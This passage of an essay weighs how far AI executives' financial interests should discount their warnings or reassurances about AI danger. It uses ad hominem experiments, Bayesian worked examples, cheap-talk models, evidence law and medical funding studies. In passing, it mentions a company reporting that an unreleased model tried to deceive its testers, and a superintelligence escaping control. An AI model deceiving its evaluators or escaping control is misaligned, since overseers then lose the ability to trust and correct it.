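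Sacks argued as Bulver did when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems the company was building, and he did not say what was wrong with Clark's reasons. Someone could treat LeCun the same way, by saying that a man who gave his career to neural networks cannot bear to think they might kill people. Both explanations might be true, but neither provides any information about neural networks.

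### How people respond to a conflict of interest

Many people do seem to treat a speaker's interests as evidence about the facts. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They gave 439 American college students a questionnaire with 12 scientific claims about medicine, energy or climate, and 12 other items to disguise the study's purpose. The claims were about invented or very obscure phenomena, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion.

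Each student saw six of these claims alone and six with an extra sentence that attacked the research, the researcher or both. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students read that the scientist's study had no control group of people who did not use the powder. Others read that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. Still others read that he had fabricated data in this study or an earlier one, that his degree was from a university with very low standards, or that other researchers thought him sloppy.

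The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Their instructions were to judge the truth of the claim rather than the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then measured how far each attack lowered support, compared with the average rating of the same claim on its own. They repeated the experiment with 199 American adults from an internet panel, aged 23 to 83.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Fall in support among students (points) | Fall in support among adults (points) |
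|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| A degree from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study. It seems to have done more among the adults, but the difference was not statistically significant. Barnes and colleagues had predicted that the flaw would matter more, because criticism of the evidence is always relevant. They had also expected an accusation of fabricating data to do the most damage, since it discredits both the scientist and the study. It did no more than the flaw alone.

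A study without a control group is poor evidence whoever ran it, but a paid consultant may still have done excellent work. The participants therefore probably gave the payment too much weight or the flaw too little. Some may not have understood the criticisms of method, although the sentences described each flaw explicitly. The participants also took almost no notice of the scientist's competence, though an honest but careless scientist can be as wrong as a dishonest one. In Williams's terms, they responded to doubts about sincerity but hardly at all to doubts about accuracy. Barnes and colleagues point out that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine, and suggest that this tactic may have helped the movement.

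People may find it easier to spot a personal attack when it is openly abusive. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was on a seven-point scale. In some dialogues, the reply attacked the first speaker as though he had asked people to take his word for something, when he had not. Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels found that participants rated these disguised attacks as less unreasonable than open abuse. A critic who answers Amodei's published reasoning with the date of Anthropic's share sale has the same advantage over an openly abusive critic, because he appears to be asking a sensible question about trust.

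Sometimes, though, it is sensible to ask whether a speaker can be trusted. The participants in Barnes's experiments had never heard of the claims and could not look at the studies, so the scientists' word was almost all the evidence they had. They may have given the consultancy too much weight, but they had good reason to consider it.

### Arguments and testimony

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from the word of others. A claim is testimony if the hearer accepts it because of who says it rather than for reasons she can check. The view that motives are irrelevant works best for arguments. If Altman published a proof of a theorem, a mathematician could check it line by line without knowing anything about OpenAI's finances. But when a company reports that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers, outsiders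 usually cannot repeat the test. If the company has exaggerated the result or left out a worse one, examining its reasoning will not reveal that.

Statements by technology leaders often combine the two.

| Statement | Kind | What a hearer can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen: AI will not decide to kill people, because a machine has no wants | Argument | Whether a machine needs wants to do great harm | Very little |
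| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Testimony | Whether the company has published one | That it has no unpublished plan |
| Huang: there is no chance of the world ending in 2030 | Testimony | Whether he has given reasons that support a figure of exactly zero | His judgement |
| Amodei: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, so the industry should slow down | Mixture | Whether faster progress would leave too little time for safety work | How much AI is speeding up work inside Anthropic |
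| Zuckerberg: Meta has seen glimpses of its systems improving themselves, so superintelligence is in sight | Mixture | Whether slow early gains are likely to lead that far | What Meta's staff saw |

Andreessen's statement is the easiest to discuss without mentioning him. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI will acquire drives and goals of its own, including ones that nobody intended. A reader can compare that argument with Andreessen's, and knowing about his investments will not help her decide between them.

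Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2025 letter that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Amodei reported something similar from Anthropic 14 months later. Zuckerberg treated this as promising, while Amodei treated it as a reason to slow down. A listener who believes both reports still has to decide which conclusion follows from them, but she can do that without trusting either man.

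Nobody can yet calculate the risk, so anyone who accepts Huang's estimate of zero or Hubinger's of 10% is relying on the judgement of the person who gave it, even though Huang's figure looks like the conclusion of an argument.

Whether a statement counts as an argument also depends on the hearer. Someone without the training to follow a technical paper on neural networks has to rely on its authors or on other experts. Barnes and colleagues cite Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman's view that lay people often have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. Even an expert who can check every step may not notice what the author has left out. A leader with money at stake could give only sound arguments and still mislead people by choosing the ones that suit him. The best protection is to read his opponents, who have a motive to point out what he omitted.

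Yudkowsky and Soares rely on testimony themselves when, like Alexander, they point to people who give the same warnings without a financial stake. They include themselves, since they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. They also name Pope Francis and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%. But if motives were irrelevant to everything, it would not matter that these people had no financial stake.

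In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that asking whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs". They also accuse some executives of being two-faced, and give Altman as an example. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Before Congress in 2023 he instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. The contrast is slightly less stark than they suggest, because he also told the senators that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. It still gives listeners some reason to be careful with Altman's testimony, but no reason to think that his 2015 claim was false.

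### Learning where a belief came from

Leaders can also ask how to respond when they learn that something other than evidence helped form their own beliefs. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. If White explains that he remembers the baby's name, Owen, he gives both a cause of his belief and a reason for it. Someone who tells Hubinger that he fears AI only because he works at Anthropic gives a cause of the fear but not a reason for it.

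The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a cause of this kind in his own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. An engineer who joined Anthropic instead of Nvidia because she wanted to live in San Francisco, and who now finds the danger of AI obvious, faces the same problem. Coxon's case is different because he chose Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, so some of his concern must have come before the job.

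Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes a way of telling when discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief should trouble the believer. She imagines a volunteer who watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and leaves convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell her that half of the volunteers saw subliminal cues in the video that made them misread the data, but they can't tell her which half she was in. She now has a 50% chance of having misread the data. She can't rule this out by recalling how compelling the data looked, because it would also have looked compelling if she had seen the cues.

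The experimenter could also have been misled by hidden cues, but she has no evidence that she was. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent, in her sense, if it does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because a sceptic could use it to undermine all their beliefs. A critic who demands that Amodei prove his shares have never affected his judgement is applying something like the stricter rule.

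The volunteer's grounds are weaker than she thought, but she has learned nothing new about pets, and her grandmother might still benefit from a puppy. Similarly, strong evidence that money or ambition had distorted Amodei's thinking would be a reason for him to be less confident and for others to rely on him less, but it would not make AI safe.

Vavova notes that people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. Amodei has financial reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, so he could suspect himself of bias and still not know whether his estimate of 10% to 25% was too high or too low. Running Anthropic may bias him, but it also gives him good grounds for his beliefs about what its models did last week.

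White is more doubtful that the origin of a belief matters in itself. He thinks Cohen's discovery is disturbing mainly because equally intelligent philosophers disagree with Cohen. On that account, Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks and now disagree about the danger of AI, should each worry more about the other's opinion than about his own career. Vavova replies that people who learned a dictator had brainwashed them would have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagreed. This could matter for claims on which the leaders of the AI industry mostly agree. If working with large models makes nearly everyone overestimate how fast the models will improve, the people who warn and the people who reassure would share the error, and their disagreement about danger would not expose it.

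Real leaders will seldom receive anything as clear as the experimenters' letter. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from worries the believer but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the believer then has a practical reason to do something about it. The head of an AI company in this position could keep his opinion and ask people who gain nothing from it to examine his evidence.

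## The view that motives change how much a speaker's word is worth

A listener who hears that Amodei expects trouble from AI, or that Huang does not, can rarely have disinterested people examine their evidence, but she still has to decide how far to believe them. Some critics would ignore any leader who profits from his claim, while Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly ignore the profit. A middle view treats the leader as a witness with an interest. His interest doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, but it does affect how much his word should add to what the listener already thinks.

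People reason like this about ordinary matters. A letting agent's assurance that a flat is quiet is only weak evidence that it is, but it doesn't suggest that the flat is noisy. It is difficult to decide how weak such evidence is, and philosophers, economists, courts and doctors have each worked on a version of that problem.

### Questions for anyone who alleges bias

An accusation of bias needs support like any other claim. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives three questions for a critic who attacks a speaker's character in order to weaken his argument:

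1. How good is the evidence for the accusation?
2. Does the speaker's character matter in this kind of discussion?
3. Does the critic conclude that people should reject the claim altogether, or only that they should give the speaker's support for it less weight?

Sacks's charge that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators is fairly strong on the second question, because Clark was writing about systems that outsiders could not examine. It is weaker on the other two, because the California laws Anthropic had supported spared small competitors, and a hidden strategy would at most have been a reason to rely less on Clark.

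Walton's book *One-Sided Arguments* adds that bias is normal in everyday argument and deserves criticism only in exchanges that are supposed to be balanced. Readers don't expect balance from an investor's essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. An official who advises a president on AI should present both sides, so it became fairer to ask about Sacks's investments once he took that job.

Walton reserves the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for a narrower charge, that the speaker doesn't practise what he preaches. His standard case is a parent who smokes but tells her child not to. The child may fairly doubt her sincerity, but he would be foolish to conclude that smoking is harmless. She may also be able to explain the inconsistency by saying that she has tried to stop but nicotine is addictive. Amodei similarly warns about AI while building it. His explanation is that others would build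 it anyway, and a critic who calls him a hypocrite has to show what is wrong with that explanation.

Sometimes an apparent inconsistency isn't real. In another of Walton's cases, a hunter accused of killing animals for amusement asks why his critic eats beef. The logician Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that the two would be comparable only if the critic became a butcher for amusement. Similarly, Amodei has asked for limits on the pace of AI development but rejected a halt, so running an AI company doesn't contradict his position, though the position may be wrong in other ways.

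Even well-supported accusations of bias are easy to make against almost anybody. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander objected that everyone is biased all the time. He noted that a liberal could discount everything he wrote because he was a well-off straight white man, and such men tend to be conservative. If bias alone disqualified a speaker, there would be nobody left to listen to. A listener therefore needs to know how much difference a particular bias makes.

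### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts on a subject she cannot judge herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use, and all of them apply to AI to some extent.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the dispute over AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other | Whether Huang replies to Amodei's reasons, and Amodei to Huang's | A practised speaker can seem better informed than he is |
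| Agreement from other experts | Surveys of AI researchers | Many of them may be repeating the same few people |
| Appraisals by people who can judge experts, including credentials | The Turing Award that Hinton and LeCun shared | The two men disagree |
| Interests and biases | Shares, customers and sources of funding | Both sides usually have some |
| Track record | Earlier predictions about AI that people can now check | Success in predicting capability may not carry over to danger |

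Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on, she should trust the unbiased one. But knowing the experts' interests only helps her choose if one seems more biased than the other, and Amodei and Huang both have billions of dollars at stake. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether people are helpless when all the experts may be biased, which he suspects is usually the case.

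Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which most people cannot assess now but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to. Huang's denial that the world will end in 2030 can be only partly tested this way, and there may be nobody left to record the result if the pessimists are right. People alive in 2031 will know that the world did not end, but not whether the chance had been zero. Their survival would also be consistent with Hubinger's estimate, since a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens.

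### How much an interested warning is worth

A probability example with invented figures can show how a speaker's interest affects a listener's beliefs. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. An expert with nothing to gain would warn her with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. An interested speaker would warn her in either case.

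If she faced 1,000 situations that looked the same to her, the danger would be real in 100 of them. The disinterested expert would warn her in 90 of those 100, and mistakenly in 90 of the other 900. Half of his 180 warnings would be right, so hearing one should raise her estimate from 10% to 50%. The interested speaker would warn her in all 1,000 and be right in only 100, so his warning should leave her estimate at 10%.

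Usually she doesn't know which kind of speaker she is listening to. Let m be the chance that he is the interested kind. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable his warning is if the danger is real than if it is not, is then

[0.9(1 − m) + m] / [0.1(1 − m) + m]

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first term accounts for the chance that he is reporting his honest judgement, and the second for the chance that he would have warned anyway. She multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio. If m is 0, the ratio is 9, the odds become even and her estimate rises to 50%. If m is 0.5, the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.55, or 1.73, and her estimate rises only to 16%. If m is 1, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%.

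Even slight suspicion makes a warning much less persuasive. If m is just 0.1, the same warning raises her estimate of the danger to 35% instead of 50%, because false warnings come mostly from the many situations in which there is no danger. Amodei certainly has something to gain, but m is the chance that such a gain would make a leader warn whatever he had found.

Her estimate never falls below 10%, however high m is, because the top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by 0.8(1 − m), which cannot be negative. A motive to warn can therefore stop a warning from being evidence of danger, but it cannot turn the warning into evidence of safety. A critic who says Amodei would warn us anyway gives the listener a reason to return to whatever she thought before he spoke, including any grounds for concern she already had.

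This fails for one kind of motive. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that an attack on a political candidate can rationally improve a voter's opinion of him if she suspects that the source is trying to deceive her. A warning about AI would be reassuring in the same way only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was not real than when it was. For example, a company's lawyers might block half of the warnings about a real danger, for fear of lawsuits, while its marketing staff always publicised an imaginary one. The ratio would then be 0.5, and a warning would lower the listener's estimate to about 5%. A critic who believes this of a company needs evidence beyond the fact that the company gains from warnings.

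The same arithmetic applies to leaders who have an interest in calm. Suppose the disinterested expert reassures people whenever he does not warn them, and a speaker with an interest in calm always reassures them. The next table shows what the listener should believe after hearing from a speaker with either interest.

| Chance that the interest decides (m) | Interest in alarm: he warns | Interest in alarm: he reassures | Interest in calm: he reassures | Interest in calm: he warns |
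|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | Never happens | 10% | Never happens |

Huang's reassurance and Amodei's warning both lose force as suspicion of the speaker grows. But if Huang said that AI might kill everyone, his interest in selling chips would be no reason to doubt him. Similarly, Anthropic's reputation for alarm would be no reason to doubt Amodei if he said that a particular fear had turned out to be baseless.

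### Why ten executives may not be ten witnesses

Goldman explains why even a long list of signatures under a warning may be very little evidence. The followers of a guru believe whatever he believes, so a listener who knows what the guru thinks learns nothing from hearing that a thousand followers agree. Partial deference can have the same effect. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If he would accept 40% of the first expert's opinions regardless of whether they were true, his agreement adds no evidence.

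A shared interest has a similar effect. Suppose that ten executives all warn of danger, and that there is a 50% chance that a common interest in alarm decides what all of them say. If it does, all ten will warn. If it doesn't, each judges for himself, and the chance that all ten warn is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, if the danger is real, and almost nothing if it is not. The likelihood ratio for the ten warnings together is

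(0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.35

which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 13%. A single warning from one of them would have raised it to 16%. Ten honest experts would quite often include one who missed the danger, so perfect agreement is itself a sign that the common interest is at work. If one of the ten had dissented, the other nine would have been far more convincing.

The estimate depends heavily on how far the speakers' reasons for warning are connected. If each executive has a separate interest, with its own 50% chance of determining what he says, each warning counts independently, the ratio of 1.73 applies ten times, and the estimate rises to 96%.

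The leaders of AI companies fall in between. Altman, Amodei and Musk all gain when people think AI is powerful, but they also compete, and each would benefit from showing that another's fears were foolish. Hubinger and Coxon worked for the same company and had seen much of the same evidence, so Hubinger's agreement adds less than an equally well-informed stranger's would. Andreessen and Sacks both invest in AI start-ups, so their reassurances aren't independent of each other either.

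Goldman worries more about a bias that affects an entire field, because an outsider can hardly detect it. He gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. Academic AI researchers don't usually own shares in Anthropic, but many of them benefit when the public thinks their subject is important. It is hard to say whether that makes them overstate its dangers or hide them.

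### What a biased speaker can still convey

This section has so far assumed that an interested speaker says the same thing whatever the truth, but most interests are weaker than that. The head of an AI company might want the government to take AI's dangers somewhat more seriously than they deserve, but not to panic over nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can communicate. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that saying the words does not in itself harm the speaker and the listener cannot check them.

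In a simple version of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The leader knows the number. The government hears what he says and chooses how strongly to respond, on the same scale. It wants its response to equal the danger, while he wants the response to exceed the danger by an amount b, his bias.

A leader who wants the government to overestimate the danger cannot credibly report the exact number. Suppose he wants its estimate to be too high by b = 0.05. If the government believed him exactly, he would report a danger of 0.30 as 0.35. The government would learn to subtract 0.05, he would learn to add more, and soon his exact figures would mean nothing. Vaguer reports can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any stable arrangement the leader reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

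Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the boundaries. At each one, the leader must be equally happy with the government's responses to the intervals on either side, or he would misreport. This requires every interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to

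NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L must be greater than zero, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The boundaries between the three are at 0.133 and 0.467. In effect, the leader can say that the danger is low, moderate or high, and "high" covers more than half of the scale.

A speaker who leans towards alarm is therefore vaguest when he is most alarmed. For one who leans towards calm, the intervals are reversed, and "low" covers more than half the range. If the bias b reaches 0.25, the leader can no longer convey anything. In this model, a precise figure from a biased speaker is no more informative than a rough word, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between a leader who says 10% and one who says 25%.

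In the model, both the leader and the government do better when he can communicate more precisely, because the government's mistakes hurt him too. An honest leader with a large shareholding therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check what he says.

Wolitzky also describes a more encouraging result by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A shopkeeper sells two products and doesn't care which one a customer buys, as long as she buys something. His praise for both is worthless, but she can believe him about which is better, because he has no reason to mislead her. In their example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also leaves the customer better off. A leader who gains from alarm in general may likewise be a good guide to whether engineered viruses or loss of control is the greater worry, provided that he gains equally from both.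 People who want to learn from interested speakers can look for other questions where the speaker gains equally from any answer.

### Advice against the adviser's known bias

Calvert (1985) argues in *The value of biased information* that a biased adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one. He treats political leaders as rational people with imperfect advisers, and finds that it can make sense for a decision maker to consult someone who shares her leanings, even if neutral advice is just as easy to get.

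For example, suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and would restrict it only if her estimate rose above 60%. The neutral expert from the earlier calculation can't change her decision, since his warning would raise her estimate only to 50%. Another adviser strongly favours the industry and will recommend restrictions only if the evidence is overwhelming. He warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. His warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises her estimate to 74%, so she restricts AI. His reassurance barely matters, because it lowers her estimate to 5% when she was not going to restrict AI anyway.

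Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a danger more clearly than a neutral adviser could. For example, an adviser who has always favoured a war and now opposes it must have learned something that changed their mind.

The minister still has to know which way the adviser is biased. On the question of extinction, this is fairly easy to tell with Huang and harder with the people who warn. When Wang wrote that superintelligence might escape control, he departed from Meta's usual optimism, but he also presented Meta as advanced and responsible. His post can be read as going against Meta's interests or serving them, depending on which of those interests one thinks matters more to him.

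Knowledge can also matter more than neutrality. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a less informed adviser who shares her aims, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, she may first have to dismiss the friendly adviser so that the informed one will keep telling her the truth. She replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. Governments face a similar choice between academics, who have fewer conflicts of interest, and company staff, who work with unreleased models every day.

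### How courts treat interested witnesses

English law once barred anyone with a financial interest in a case from testifying. Parliament abolished that rule for most witnesses in 1843 and for the parties to civil cases in 1851, and American states followed. The rule had deprived courts of evidence, because too many of the people who knew what had happened also had something to gain.

Modern courts let a witness who may be biased testify, and let the other side attack his credibility, which American lawyers call impeachment. A lawyer may ask about his family ties to one of the parties, or how much money he will make if that party wins. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Abel* (1984) that bias includes any relationship that might lead a witness to slant his testimony, even unconsciously. The jury then decides how much weight to give his testimony.

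American courts give extra credence to some statements that harm the speaker. They normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. One exception applies when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to his financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence resembles such a statement, since he made it while his employer was preparing to sell shares.

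In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging parts of what someone says. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car, and he confessed but said that the drugs belonged to someone else. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine hurt him, but blaming the other man might have earned him a lighter sentence, so that part deserved no special trust just because it came in the same confession. A reader can divide a chief executive's essay in the same way. Amodei speaks against his interest when he reports that AI is becoming dangerous faster than his company can make it safe, because this gives customers and regulators a reason to worry about Anthropic. He is no longer doing so when he goes on to propose that the leading companies agree on a pace.

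A third rule limits the use of a witness's earlier statements to answer a charge that she invented her testimony for some advantage. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), a child had accused her father of abuse, and his lawyers argued that she had made it up so that she could live with her mother. The prosecution called six witnesses to repeat what the child had told them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that her earlier statements could rebut the charge of invention only if she had made them before she had the alleged motive. If she made them afterward, the same motive could have produced them too.

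By this reasoning, a technology leader's most useful statements about AI are those he made before he had a company to protect. But it can be hard to tell when a motive began, because someone may hope to found a company, or want to be known as a visionary, long before he owns any shares.

These rules have survived because judges find them workable, but nobody has shown how often they lead juries to the right answer. Witnesses also testify under oath, can be punished for perjury and face questions from a hostile lawyer, none of which applies to a chief executive posting on X.

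### The size of the discount in medicine

Researchers can put a number on the discount in medicine, because drug companies and independent bodies both pay for trials. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical research. It covered 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

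Lundh and colleagues found that the industry's studies were about as good as other studies on most standard measures of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Companies may also have tested their products against weak alternatives, left unwelcome results unpublished, or chosen more promising drugs to study.

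The first of these figures gives a rough value for m. Suppose half of independent studies favour the drug. The share of industry studies that favour it is then 1.27 times as large, or 63.5%. If the whole difference came from industry studies that would have favoured the drug whatever its merits, such studies would make up 27% of the industry's total, and m would be 0.27. A warning in the earlier example would then raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 23%, whereas a disinterested warning would raise it to 50%.

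A smaller study that Goldman cites implies a much larger discount. Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) looked at economic analyses of new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. The same reasoning puts m at about 0.87, so a warning would raise the listener's estimate only to 11%. This figure is shaky because the study covered just 44 articles. But economic analyses leave more to the writer's judgement than a count of surviving patients does. The larger discount, together with the gap that Lundh and colleagues found between results and conclusions, suggests that money has more influence where people have more room to interpret, and estimates of the risk from AI are almost entirely interpretation.

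Readers can also discount claims too much. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the main public funder of American medical research), or no source of funding. The 269 doctors who replied were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But their odds of being willing to prescribe it were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the same trial had public funding. The reduction was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

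A good design limits how much a sponsor can influence the results, so a rigorous trial should have lost less credibility than a sloppy one. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the experiment, responded that doctors should judge a trial by its methods and data. The doctors' distrust was partly excusable, because they could not know what other trials the company had run but not published. Someone reading a careful safety test from Anthropic or Meta is in the same position. The company's interest in the result is a better reason to ask what the company left out than to reject the test.

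### Why the figures do not carry over to AI

Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect of funding because thousands of trials already existed, many run by people with no stake in the drug. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for warnings of extinction because they cannot count how often interested and disinterested experts were right about superintelligence. Disinterested experts also usually cannot study the most advanced models until a company releases them. And while a drug company has a plain interest in good news about its drug, the head of an AI company has reasons both to exaggerate and to downplay the risk.

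A different problem with the economists' models is that they assume the speaker knows the truth and is deciding how much of it to reveal. Amodei and Huang know things about their own companies that outsiders do not, but neither knows how dangerous a machine that nobody has built would be.

The calculation with m has the same weakness, because it assumes that a disinterested expert is nine times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. That would be impressive skill in a subject with no past cases to learn from. If the honest expert instead warned with probability 0.6 when the danger was real and 0.4 when it was not, his warning would raise the listener's estimate only from 10% to 14%. If she distrusted his motives completely, her estimate would stay at 10%, just four percentage points lower. Whether experts have a financial stake therefore hardly matters when they know so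 little about the danger.

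## Whether the leaders believe what they say

Amodei gains in some ways when people fear AI, but a listener can't tell from that whether he fears it himself. Surgeons earn more by operating than by sending patients home, yet most who recommend an operation believe the patient needs it.

### How much people overrate self-interest

People also tend to exaggerate how much self-interest influences others. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported an experiment that asked students whether they would give blood. According to *Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes*, 63% said they would do it for nothing and 73% for $15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the students guessed that only 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing and 62% for $15. They expected the money to have about three times as much effect on their peers as their own answers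 showed.

Brick, Fillon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 Americans and 799 Britons in *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021). Participants in both countries overestimated the effect of payment by nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-sized error. The researchers also repeated a study in which people guess how smokers and non-smokers feel about rules on smoking. Participants again overestimated the effect of self-interest, by 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other.

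One objection to the blood experiment is that the students may have judged their peers correctly but overestimated their own willingness to donate, since only about 3% of people give blood. This objection applies less to the smoking study, because its participants gave opinions instead of promises. The smoking study is also closer to the dispute over AI, in which leaders give opinions on rules that would affect them.

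Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, found a similar error about bias. They asked married couples how responsible each partner was for good and bad events in the marriage, then asked each partner to guess the other's answers. People expected their partners to take credit for the good events and deny responsibility for the bad ones, but the partners had admitted their share of both, according to the summary in *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*. Kruger and Gilovich found much the same among people who played video games, debated or threw darts together.

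*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, suggests one reason for errors like these. People look inward for signs of bias, find none, and conclude that they are unbiased, but they trust other people's introspection less. When Huang suspects that people who want regulation have ulterior motives, he is judging them from the outside, as they judge him.

These experiments show that people readily accuse others of insincerity even when the accusation is wrong. They don't show that critics overrate the influence of money on the head of a trillion-dollar company, because he has far more at stake than a student offered $15. A critic who calls a leader insincere needs evidence about what the leader believes, and four kinds are available.

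### What they said before they had a stake

A leader's statements from before he had anything to gain are useful for the same reason that American courts accept such statements from a witness accused of making up a story. Alexander relies heavily on such statements, writing that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His first example is a conversation Amodei took part in on 27 October 2013.

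Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He met Yudkowsky and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded to study how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, along with a transcript that it had edited and paraphrased. The conversation shows that Amodei thought the subject worth arguing about at length when he had no financial stake in it. But he spent much of the conversation arguing that the danger was less likely than Yudkowsky thought.

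Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people smile and, once powerful enough, fills the world with artificial smiling faces. Amodei objected that an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy, so it would be strange for its designers to give it such a crude goal. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make a disabling mistake about how the world works. Making an AI safe might therefore overlap to some extent with making it work at all. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe. Amodei was also more hopeful about governments, and pointed out that NASA takes the risk from asteroids seriously.

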